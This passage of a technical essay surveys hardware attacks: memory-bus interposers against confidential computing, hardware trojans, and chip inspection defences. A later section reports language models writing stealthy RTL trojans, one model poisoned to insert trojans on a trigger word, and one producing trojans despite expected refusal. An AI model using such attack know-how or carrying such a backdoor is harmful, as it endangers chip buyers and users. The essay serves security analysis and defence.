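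The processor encrypts these environments' data before it leaves the chip, but the data still travels over wires that somebody in the data centre can reach. An attacker can tap those wires with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*) learned a program's pattern of memory accesses from the addresses, which were not encrypted. Equipment for such work supposedly cost about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) tapped the bus for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

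| Attack | Memory | Cost | Physical access | What researchers read or forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4, DDR5 | About $10 | One-time, to the memory module | Forged AMD attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Interposer | Read and changed SGX memory; forged AMD attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Interposer | Extracted SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer | Extracted Intel attestation key and signing keys inside an AMD guest |
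| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Brief visit to install an interposer | Read a TDX guest's memory; forged TDX attestation |

All five also assume control of the host's software, which a dishonest provider already has. WireTap took 45 minutes to extract its key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

BadRAM needs no interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) altered this chip's contents so that two addresses led to the same memory cells, which let them copy and replace a guest's encrypted data through the second address. AMD added a startup check for such aliases, which Intel already had. Keysight (2025) explains that Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer behaves normally during startup and creates the aliases afterwards.

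### Deterministic encryption and missing freshness

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically. For a fixed key K, the ciphertext depends only on the address a and the data m:

c = E_K(a, m)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times, so an observer who cannot decrypt the data can still recognise when it repeats. For example, a program signing with ECDSA might process the secret nonce four bits at a time, using each group to pick one of 16 table entries. Only 16 ciphertexts can then appear at the address where the program stores its choice. An attacker who knows which ciphertext belongs to which entry can read a 256-bit nonce in 64 steps, and one nonce is enough to calculate the private key, as in the EUCLEAK attack.

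Chuang and colleagues used this kind of matching to extract Intel's attestation key from a single signing operation. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a guest on AMD's Zen 5, even though the code was constant-time and AMD had introduced a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. The feature only prevents software from reading the ciphertext, so it doesn't stop an interposer that reads it directly from the memory bus.

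The other gap is freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. An attacker can save an old ciphertext and later put it back at the same address, where it still decrypts correctly. An integrity code alone does not prevent this, because the attacker can save and restore the old code along with the data. The usual solution is to include a version number v that changes with every write, so that c = E_K(a, v, m), and keep the current version numbers where the attacker cannot change them undetected.

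Intel's earlier SGX for ordinary PCs did this, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that it resisted this class of attack. Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Moving to servers raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, which holds about 17 billion 64-byte lines. Eight-byte version numbers for all of them would occupy 128 gigabytes. These would have to be stored in the same exposed memory, protected by further layers of checks, and each access might need several extra reads.

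*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness by blocking writes to memory. An interposer makes the memory module reject a write as damaged and suppresses the error report, so the processor continues with the old data. When TDX's trusted firmware tries to fill a new page table with empty entries, the attacker's earlier data stays in place and is used as the page table. The attacker's virtual machine can then access any physical address.

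From there the researchers corrupted the settings of a victim's virtual machine to switch on debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five succeeds 97% of the time. They copied out the victim's memory and restored the original settings. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor signed it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

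A formal proof of the TDX firmware would not have prevented the DDRop attack. The firmware does write the empty entries, but DDRop, like Rowhammer, breaks the assumption that memory keeps what software writes to it.

The same weakness affects stored data. A laptop can limit PIN guesses only if nobody can restore the state from before the wrong guesses, and some flash chips include a protected counter to prevent such rollback. *Hello Again* (2026) describes using an interposer on a laptop's flash chip to defeat this protection and brute-force Windows Hello PINs. On AMD systems, the attack works even if the flash chip has no flaw.

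### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives much the same reply on memory aliasing. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities and pointed to its 2021 paper, which says this encryption does not protect against replay by an attacker with physical access.

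Intel recommends a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, on recent Xeon processors. This mode helps against aliasing and would have prevented DDRop's attack on the victim's debug setting, but it would not have prevented the forged measurement. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on existing processors, so a full fix requires new hardware.

The vendors' position is consistent, but it leaves little of the protection customers thought they were buying. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. On current hardware, vendors can honestly promise protection only from the provider's software and from staff who cannot open a machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as ways for an attacker to get the access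 that DDRop needs.

AMD sometimes repairs flaws outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware fixes for an attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the security processor, which manages SEV-SNP. Firmware changes were enough to fix that flaw, whereas the interposer attacks exploit the encryption circuit itself.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen guest because an attacker can use it on any computer. With the key that Chuang and colleagues extracted, an attacker can sign false TDX or SGX reports even on a machine with no protection running. The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at leisure and then impersonate a secure machine to customers elsewhere. The researchers used forged reports to deceive services on the Ethereum blockchain. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPU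 computing with a report from a different computer.

Keys can also leak without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attacker gains control of the security processor, then reads the seed through a flaw in the circuit that guards the chip's fuses.

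Relying parties have responded by asking where a chip is as well as what it is running. Some accept only particular processors they know are in secure buildings, and others require evidence that a reputable cloud provider operates the machine. Intel suggests that owners identify their platforms by the certificates they hold. These measures make attestation useful again, but they require relying parties to trust the operator, which the technology was meant to make unnecessary.

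## Malicious circuits added during chip design or manufacture

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. The trojan is in every chip made from the altered design, whereas interposers and voltage glitches require access to each machine. An attacker may need only an ordinary program or a network message to use the trojan against a verified kernel.

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger is a circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular value in a register. The payload then does the damage, for example by switching off memory protection.

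### From bought-in blocks to silicon

Few companies make a chip alone. Most buy finished design blocks, such as memory controllers, and combine them with their own RTL. Tools turn the RTL into a layout, and a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, then builds the circuit using masks, the stencils for each layer. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that different teams, often in different countries, carry out these steps, and that a rogue engineer at any step could alter the chip.

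| Stage | Who could alter the chip | What a proof about the RTL would still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in blocks | The supplier or its staff | Behaviour the specification forbids, if the proof covers the block |
| The company's own RTL | Employees, contractors, makers of design tools | The same, if the proof is about the final version |
| Synthesis into gates | Whoever controls the synthesis tool | Nothing, unless an equivalence check links the gates to the RTL |
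| Layout | The design company or an outside contractor | Nothing, unless a further check compares the layout with the gates |
| Masks and fabrication | Mask makers and the foundry | Nothing |

Formal verification is most useful against changes to the RTL. Suppose a trojan grants kernel privileges to any program that adds two numbers whose sum is a particular 64-bit value. The instruction set does not let an addition change privileges, so a refinement proof fails at the add instruction, however rarely the value occurs.

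A refinement proof would not rule out every trojan in the RTL. A trojan that freezes the processor can satisfy the usual refinement conditions, because they allow clock cycles in which no instruction completes. Ruling it out takes a separate proof that the processor always makes progress. A trojan that leaks a key through timing violates a leakage contract but not the instruction set specification, and one that leaks a key through power consumption may violate neither.

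The buyer may also lack the RTL needed for a proof. Many new processors combine chiplets, separately manufactured pieces of silicon, in one package, and a bought-in chiplet arrives finished. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, describe how a trojan in a chiplet could abuse cache coherence, the system that keeps copies of the same data consistent. Coherence works below the operating system's permissions, so false messages from a malicious chiplet could change memory that the page tables protect.

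Attackers can also introduce trojans through design tools, now that engineers use language models to write RTL. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers planted malicious examples in a model's training data. When a request contained a chosen word, such as "secure", the model could insert a trojan into otherwise valid code.

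### Why testing misses a rare trigger

A trigger that compares 64 wires with a fixed value needs about 63 two-input gates, plus some inverters. If each test puts a random value on those wires, one test in 2^64 sets the trojan off. At a billion tests per second, the average time to a hit is

2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

A year of testing has a 0.17% chance of finding the trojan. The table also includes simulated RTL, using the open-source C910's speed of 26 instructions per second. It assumes that each instruction tries one value.

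| Width of trigger | Simulated RTL, 26 tests per second | Finished chip, a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 42 minutes | 66 microseconds |
| 32 bits | 5 years | 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 22 billion years | 585 years |

Each extra bit in the trigger requires about one more gate and doubles the tester's work. Testers also can't target the trigger, because they don't know which wires feed it.

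A more elaborate trigger takes more circuitry and is easier to notice when somebody examines the chip. A trojan with no trigger can be much smaller, but it is always active, so tests are more likely to reveal it. Researchers have handled this trade-off in different ways in the trojans they have built.

### A malicious processor with 1,341 extra gates

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues altered the register-transfer-level (RTL) design of Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.79 million gates. They added general mechanisms that let an attacker choose the attack later, rather than building in one fixed attack.

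The smaller mechanism took 959 gates and 68 lines of code. When it detects a chosen sequence of bytes, it bypasses memory permissions. An unprivileged program used it to find its own record in the kernel's memory and give itself administrator rights.

The other mechanism, called shadow mode, took 1,341 gates and 117 lines. It runs hidden code from a reserved part of the cache, where the operating system cannot see it. King and colleagues used it for a login backdoor:

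1. The attacker sends the machine a network packet that nobody asked for.
2. The operating system reads the packet to check that it arrived intact, then discards it. As the bytes pass through the processor, the trojan recognises its trigger and loads the rest of the packet as hidden code.
3. The hidden code waits for somebody to log in with the password "letmein" and makes the password check succeed.
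4. After the login, the hidden code removes itself.

The operating system behaves correctly throughout, so proving it correct would not stop the attack. The backdoor ran under Linux on a reprogrammable chip at the processor's normal clock speed. An intruder who logged in through the backdoor and stole the password file slowed other programs by 1.34% on average, compared with 1.32% for an intruder who knew the real password. Leaving the backdoor active all the time slowed them by 13%, making it more conspicuous.

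King and colleagues thought ordinary testing might well miss such circuits even if the attacker took no precautions. By their count, a processor with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache has at least 2^655,872 possible states. A refinement proof would have exposed both mechanisms, because they are in the RTL and make the processor violate its instruction set specification. An attacker at the foundry, however, receives the layout after any such proof is finished.

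### Changing dopants instead of wires

Transistors work because manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Some dopants make a region n-type and others make it p-type. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) showed that swapping the two types in a few transistors can make a gate output a constant 1 or 0. The swap adds no gates or wires and leaves the metal and polysilicon layers unchanged, so the chip looks normal under ordinary optical inspection.

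They applied this to a random number generator based on published descriptions of the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It was not Intel's own circuit. The generator computes each 128-bit random number r by encrypting one secret value with another:

r = AES_K(c)

K and c are both 128 bits long and normally change constantly. The trojan holds all of K and all but 32 bits of c constant. Anyone who knows the constant bits has only about four billion possibilities to try for each random number, instead of 2^128, and can therefore find an encryption key made from it. The trojan alters four transistors in each of 224 storage cells, or 896 in all.

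This trojan needs no trigger, because its output looks right. AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the generator's numbers passed the standard NIST randomness tests. The generator also tests itself whenever it powers up, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. The attacker can choose the frozen bits freely and search in simulation for a choice that gives the right checksum, as about one in four billion does. The self-test was also the only functional check the trojan had to pass, since Intel had left out the usual test connections to keep attackers from using them.

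A second dopant trojan targeted a masked encryption circuit. It left the circuit's output unchanged but made one part draw extra power for certain data, regardless of the random mask. In simulation, an attacker who knew about the change could pick out the key almost perfectly, while common power attacks worked no better than before. A proof that the gates mask their secrets correctly would still hold for the design, but not for the altered chip.

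Inspectors can detect altered dopants by stripping a chip layer by layer and imaging it with an electron microscope, according to Yang and colleagues. Software can also reduce the damage from a bad random number generator. A verified kernel can combine several sources of randomness, so an attacker has to predict all of them. In *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, Schneier was wary of Intel's advice to use the hardware's output directly instead of passing it through a strong software generator.

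### The A2 capacitor

Yang and colleagues wanted a trojan with a proper trigger that was small enough for a foundry to add to a finished layout. A digital trigger that counts events needs hundreds of gates, so they used a capacitor instead.

Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor C₁ shares its charge with a larger one, C₂. If the supply voltage is V and the larger capacitor is at V₀, its voltage rises by

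ΔV = C₁(V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

Charge also leaks away constantly. Suppose C₂ is ten times C₁ and the trojan fires at 70% of the supply voltage. If the wire switches so fast that leakage has little effect, 13 switches are enough. If 5% of the supply voltage leaks away between switches, the capacitor never gets above half the supply voltage and the trojan stays off. The trigger therefore responds only to rapid bursts of switching, and it resets itself afterwards.

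The researchers connected the capacitor to a wire that signals division by zero in the OR1200, an open-source processor. Normal programs rarely divide by zero, but an attacker's program can do so repeatedly until the capacitor is full. One extra gate then sets the bit that gives the running program full control of the processor. A kernel's isolation proof assumes that dividing by zero, however often, cannot give a program this control.

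The trigger takes up about as much space as a single ordinary gate. Typical layouts use only 60 to 70% of their area for gates, so a foundry has room to add it. The researchers had the processor manufactured with the trojan inside, and the attack worked on the real chip. A varied set of benchmark programs did not activate the trigger.

No proof about the RTL could have found A2, because the RTL was correct. Even if the design company got the altered layout back, a digital simulation would treat the wires as ones and zeros and leave out the charge that the trigger depends on. Simulating the analogue behaviour of a whole processor is impractical. A wire that rarely switches is not suspicious in itself, since about 3% of the processor's wires hardly switched at all in one benchmark.

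One proposed defence is a detector built into the chip, described in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018). Another, in *When Capacitors Attack*, applies formal methods to a large class of capacitor-based trojans. A hardware model that includes charge could in principle show what A2 does. But the analysis would have to start from the layout the foundry actually used, which a malicious foundry would not hand over.

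### Language models that insert and detect trojans

Building trojans used to take considerable expertise, but Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri cite a hardware-attack competition in which people with very little hardware experience used AI to insert serious trojans.

Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanGYM*, asked four language models to hide four kinds of trojan in the RTL of four designs: a memory, an encryption block, a serial port and a RISC-V processor. A neural-network detector then examined each result. If the detector found the trojan, the model received its report and tried again, up to four attempts in all. The share of trojans that evaded detection rose from 12.5% after the first attempt to 36% after the last.

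The paper presents the remaining 64% as detected, which overstates the detector's performance. In about 40% of all cases, the design did not compile or failed its ordinary tests, so the detector caught a working trojan only about a quarter of the time. In 16 tasks, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced 11 trojans that escaped detection, four that did not work, and one that the detector caught. The other three models each had four trojans escape, so newer models would probably do better.

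*CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write 15 trojans for five designs, guided by a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses and a map of how data flows through each design. All 15 compiled, worked when triggered, and stayed dormant through 100,000 random tests. Sreekumar and colleagues had avoided GPT-5 because they expected it to refuse, but it wrote these trojans, so a model's safeguards are not a dependable barrier.

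Surviving 100,000 random tests is weak evidence of stealth, however. The trojan that CITADEL put in an encryption circuit makes the circuit reuse the previous block of data when 16 bits match a pattern. If every test loads a random block while the circuit is idle, the trigger should fire about once in 65,536 tests, and the chance that it never fires in 100,000 tests is 22%. A finished chip running at full speed would activate the trojan almost at once. Thangellamudi and colleagues also write that their trojans evade existing detectors, but give no results to support this.

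Results on the defending side look much better at first sight. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models trained on RTL to convert code into lists of numbers, which a simpler program classifies. The system scored 0.99 out of 1 at recognising modules with trojans on F1, a measure that penalises both missed trojans and false alarms. It scored 0.93 at identifying the lines involved. The true trojan lines consistently ranked among the most suspicious 3 to 5%, which could save a human reviewer a lot of reading.

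These scores are weaker evidence about real chips than they appear. About 80% of the modules in the benchmark contained trojans, so a program that answered "trojan" every time would score 0.89. GPT-4.1 generated all of the trojans, and the system may have learned patterns specific to that model's output. Each clean design also appeared in four altered versions, and the paper does not say whether versions of the same design appeared in both the training and the test data.

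The biggest problem is false alarms. The system found 99% of trojans, and 99% of its alarms were correct, but it still wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean modules. If one module in 10,000 had a trojan, the system would probably flag that one and about 400 clean ones. Its flags could still help reviewers decide what to check first, but they cannot replace a proof, which either covers a module completely or shows where it fails.

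### Few confirmed cases

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Confirmed cases of malicious changes to commercial chips are still very scarce, and the best-known candidate is disputed. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods announced that they had found a backdoor in the Actel ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military customers. They had extracted a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions, including access to the protected configuration. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing a way around its customers' security and described an internal test facility. Critics thought a leftover test function was more likely than sabotage, and nobody has shown that an outsider put it there. A hidden function with an extractable key is still dangerous to the chip's owner, whatever its origin.

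One explanation for the scarcity of known trojans is that few exist. An attacker needs someone inside a design company or factory, may wait years for the chip to reach its target, and leaves physical evidence in every copy. A foundry caught inserting one could lose all its customers. As with Spectre, software bugs have usually been an easier option.

The other explanation is that people rarely find them. Thorough inspection is expensive and destroys the chip, so few chips undergo it. If one chip design in 1,000 had a trojan, laboratories could examine 100 designs without missing any trojans and still have about a 90% chance of finding none. A careful attacker might also make the trojan look like a mistake. There is no evidence that anyone planted GhostWrite, the bug that lets any program on T-Head's C910 write to any memory address, but a deliberate version could have looked identical.

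I find the first explanation more convincing for mass-market chips, because independent researchers study them closely and would probably have found any crude trojans.

The record is much less reassuring about a trojan aimed at one important buyer. Yang and colleagues argue that better software security pushes attackers towards lower layers, so an organisation that runs a verified stack has more reason than most to ask who designed and made its chips.

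## Trusted factories and ways to inspect a finished chip

A buyer who needs a chip to match its design can have it made in a trusted factory, limit what an untrusted factory can change, or inspect the finished chip. All three options assume that the design is sound. If the RTL already contains a trojan, a factory that follows the design will build the trojan into the chip, and an inspector will find that the chip matches its layout.

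### Accredited factories

The US Department of Defense began its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004, with IBM as the main manufacturer. The department vets companies' staff, sites and procedures, and accredits them for steps from design and mask-making to packaging. An accredited factory can build any circuit, and designers don't need to hide their designs from it. But this vetting gives no direct evidence about a particular chip.

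The programme's first contract with IBM was worth about $600 million over ten years. Military orders are only around 1% of the world chip market, too little to support a leading factory, so the programme depends on commercial companies staying in the business. IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018. A smaller number in a process's name means a newer process with denser transistors. In 2023, GlobalFoundries won another ten-year defence contract, worth up to $3.1 billion. Its most advanced process is 12 nanometres, several generations behind the current 2-nanometre processes.

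Around 2020, defence officials began to favour "quantifiable assurance", which lets the department buy from ordinary commercial factories if it collects enough evidence that the chips are right. The evidence comes from tests, records and inspections. This approach gives the department access to modern manufacturing processes, but the evidence can be no more reliable than the methods used to collect it.

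The US government has also funded advanced chip production at home. It awarded Intel up to $3 billion for defence chips in 2024 and took a stake of about 10% in the company in 2025. A 2022 law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, starting in December 2027. As of 2026, accreditation is only one part of US policy, which relies increasingly on where a chip comes from and what evidence accompanies it.

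A domestic factory could still employ a rogue engineer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends authenticating the layout files, restricting access to them and logging every change. These measures are cheap compared with any form of inspection.

### Hiding part of the design

In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted factory then adds the upper layers, which need less advanced equipment. The first factory gets a design with many of the connections between gates missing, so it can't easily tell which gate controls memory permissions.

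Layout tools place connected gates close together to keep wires short, which reveals a lot about the missing connections. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this in 2013 to guess the missing connections in a set of benchmark circuits, and got 96% right on average. Imeson and colleagues proposed a stronger standard the same year. For every gate, the visible part of the layout should contain at least k gates that could play its role, so an attacker who picks one has at most a 1/k chance of hitting the intended target. Meeting this standard requires moving more wires to the upper layers, which makes the chip larger and slower.

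Logic locking hides the chip's function instead of its wiring. The designer inserts extra gates that each take one bit of a secret key, and loads the key after manufacture. If a wire carries w and the extra gate computes w XOR k, the circuit works only when k is 0, while another gate might need its key bit to be 1. A chip with 128 of these gates has 2^128 possible keys.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed in 2015 that an attacker rarely has to try many of them. The attacker needs the locked circuit, which the factory has, and one working chip:

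1. A solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs.
2. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The solver discards every key that gives a different answer.
4. The process repeats until all the remaining keys behave identically.

If each answer eliminates half the keys, 128 answers are enough. The researchers unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits, covering all six locking methods they examined. Later schemes make each answer eliminate very few keys, but a wrong key then gives the right output almost all the time. Attackers have also found ways to identify and remove the added circuitry.

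A factory making the first batch of a new design may not have a working chip to test, but it can buy one later and alter the next batch. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with a hardened layout so that security does not depend only on the key. *ZTEE*, an essay by the Ethereum research group Flashbots, adds that locking mainly assures the designer that the factory is not stealing or misusing the design. A user who also distrusts the designer gains little from locking.

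### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Wahby, Howald and colleagues proposed a different use for an old but trusted factory in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016). An ASIC is a chip made for one particular task. In their design, a fast chip from an untrusted factory does the calculation and proves the answer is right. A slow chip from the trusted factory checks the proof, which can take much less work than repeating the calculation.

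The central step lets the slow chip check a large sum without adding it up. Suppose the sum is 3 + 5 + 2 + 7 = 17. These four numbers are the values of

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The fast chip claims that the total is 17. It also sends 8 + x, which is the sum of f(x, 0) and f(x, 1). The slow chip sets x to 0 and then 1, and checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The slow chip picks a random value, say x = 2. The formula gives 10, so f(2, 0) and f(2, 1) should add up to 10.
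3. The fast chip sends f(2, y) = 1 + 8y. The slow chip checks that 1 + 9 = 10.
4. The slow chip picks y = 3, which gives 25, and confirms for itself that f(2, 3) = 25.

If the fast chip had claimed 18, it could have passed the first check by sending 8 + 2x. But this formula agrees with the true one only at x = 0. If the random choice is any other value, the fast chip has to support further false claims until the slow chip calculates the true value and detects the error. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the chance that a random choice lets a false claim pass is negligible. A sum of a million values needs only 20 rounds.

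In a real circuit, the last value depends on the results of the previous layer of operations. The slow chip treats that value as a new claim about the previous layer and works backwards to the inputs, which it already has. For 20 layers of a million operations each, the fast chip sends fewer than 3,000 numbers in reply. The slow chip also has to read all the inputs and outputs, and it needs fresh random values and some trusted preparation for every run.

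The fast chip does most of the extra work, because constructing the proof takes many times more work than the calculation itself. The design is worthwhile only if the fast chip's manufacturing process is far more advanced than the trusted one. By the traditional rule of thumb, energy per operation falls with the cube of transistor length, so moving from 350 to 7 nanometres would cut it by a factor of 125,000, though actual gains have been smaller. With roughly this gap between the two processes, the researchers' design, Zebra, matched or beat a chip made with the trusted process alone on suitable calculations.

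The method suits large, regular calculations that are mostly arithmetic, with few decisions that depend on the data. An operating-system kernel is very different, so the method could protect a cryptographic accelerator but not the main processor. It also protects only the correctness of the answer, so the untrusted chip, which has access to the data, could still leak it or stop working.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

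The best public test of inspection is a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which used four real chips from processes between 90 and 28 nanometres. A red team made ten changes per chip, adding four standard cells (ready-made blocks that each perform a small logical function) and replacing six. A blue team had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

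Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because it could not alter finished chips. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design files.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time per mm² |
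|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 16 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 12 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 50 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 37 hours |

The team found 37 of 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. A person can look through 517 pictures, so false alarms are not a serious obstacle here. Dust and debris hid or distorted 161 cells, which suggests a cleaner laboratory would do better. But the images show only the lowest layer, so the method would miss a trojan made entirely by rerouting wires higher up. The experiment also included no analogue trojan like A2, which charges a capacitor.

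The three misses at 28 nanometres could have come from poor images or from cells that look alike. To find out which, Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images, averaged up to 50 of each type of cell to remove noise, and compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns, so better images of the vias would not tell them apart. Most of the similar pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

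To show what this allows, the researchers swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of the Ibex processor core. In simulation, the processor then treated all code as fully privileged. The researchers did not manufacture the altered design. This trojan has no trigger, so it is always active, and a test that attempted a forbidden access would expose it at once. A stealthier trojan would need more swaps.

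As a remedy, the designer can tell the layout tools not to use the nine types of cell in those five pairs. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding these cells increased the Ibex design's area by only 0.013% and its power by 0.022%. The new comparison method found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that the blue team had missed. It reduced false alarms at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91 for replaced cells, but raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright specks in the images looked like vias.

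### X-ray imaging

X-rays can show the wiring as well as the transistors. In ptychography, a narrow beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, and software reconstructs an image from the scattered X-rays. *SLS-2* cites a 2017 study that mapped a 10-micrometre-wide region of an Intel chip at a resolution of 15 nanometres. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that by 2024 researchers in Switzerland had reached 4 nanometres on a commercial chip from a 7-nanometre process.

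That is sharp enough for any current chip, but the imaging is very slow. The 2024 image took 40 hours of data collection, at 14,000 resolution elements per second. At that rate, if each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, a square millimetre of circuitry 5 micrometres thick would take almost 180 years. Fattaruso writes in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that brighter beams could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. The square millimetre would then take between four and five years.

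Other experiments aimed for speed. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) scanned a cube 20 micrometres wide in under three hours in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*. Covering a square millimetre would take 2,500 such cubes, or about ten months of scanning. A variant called laminography suits flat objects such as chips and has reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made with a 16-nanometre process. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that machine learning can make laminography up to 9.57 times faster by reconstructing the image from fewer viewing angles.

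All of these results came from synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a building. Commercial laboratory machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). Some experimental machines reach 100 to 150 nanometres, but with more destructive sample preparation.

### Infrared light through the back

In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes a way to photograph a chip's lowest metal layer by shining infrared light through the back of the chip. This works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths just beyond 1,000 nanometres. An ordinary digital camera can record the reflection with its infrared filter removed. The chip can stay on its circuit board and keeps working afterwards, but its package must leave the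 back of the silicon exposed, as many packages in phones do.

Each pixel in one of Huang's images spans 1.67 micrometres, while a logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The method therefore shows memory blocks and large functional units but not single gates. If gates are roughly square, the 1,341 gates of King and colleagues' "shadow mode" would cover about 300 pixels when packed together. A2's trigger, about the size of one gate, would cover less than one pixel, and altered dopants would not show at all.

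Huang proposes combining the camera with a self-test. A trojan needs extra circuitry to fake the answers to a self-test, and that circuitry becomes large enough to photograph if the test mixes enough of the chip's internal state into its result. He estimates that a few bits of state would suffice at 28 nanometres, but his calculation is rough and nobody has proved a minimum size for the faking circuitry.

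A later article on Huang's blog bunniestudios, *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), tests the idea on hidden memory in a 22-nanometre chip. Infrared images reveal every memory block, so nobody could conceal an extra block of several kilobytes. The images might not reveal one extra row inside an existing block, where someone with enough control at the factory could hide a few dozen bytes. That is enough for a copy of an encryption key, although the attacker would also have to hide the circuitry that uses it.

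Inspecting a chip with a camera conflicts with protecting it against physical attack. Flashbots points out that tamper-detecting meshes and opaque coatings on the back of a chip also block the camera. Taking the picture before applying the coating works for a private owner, but not for someone who relies on a chip in a distant data centre.

### Why hardware has no file hash

A hash function condenses a file into a short value that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Experts can therefore review a program once and publish its hash, and every user can confirm in seconds, just before running their copy, that it is the same program. In bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, Huang argues that chips have no comparable check.

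No quick measurement shows that two chips with the same label are identical. Thorough checks destroy the chip, so a chip that passes can't be used. Even after a check that leaves the chip intact, couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff may handle it before it reaches its owner. Huang concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", because publishing a design doesn't show that a given chip follows it. Checking software by its hash also depends on a trustworthy processor, since a malicious one could report the right hash for the wrong program.

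Huang's interim solution is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the owner configures by loading a file. The owner can check the file against its hash and place the circuit at random positions each time, so a factory that tampers with a few cells cannot know what they will be used for. An FPGA is slower and uses more power than a dedicated chip, and its silicon is usually a closed design.

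### How many chips to destroy

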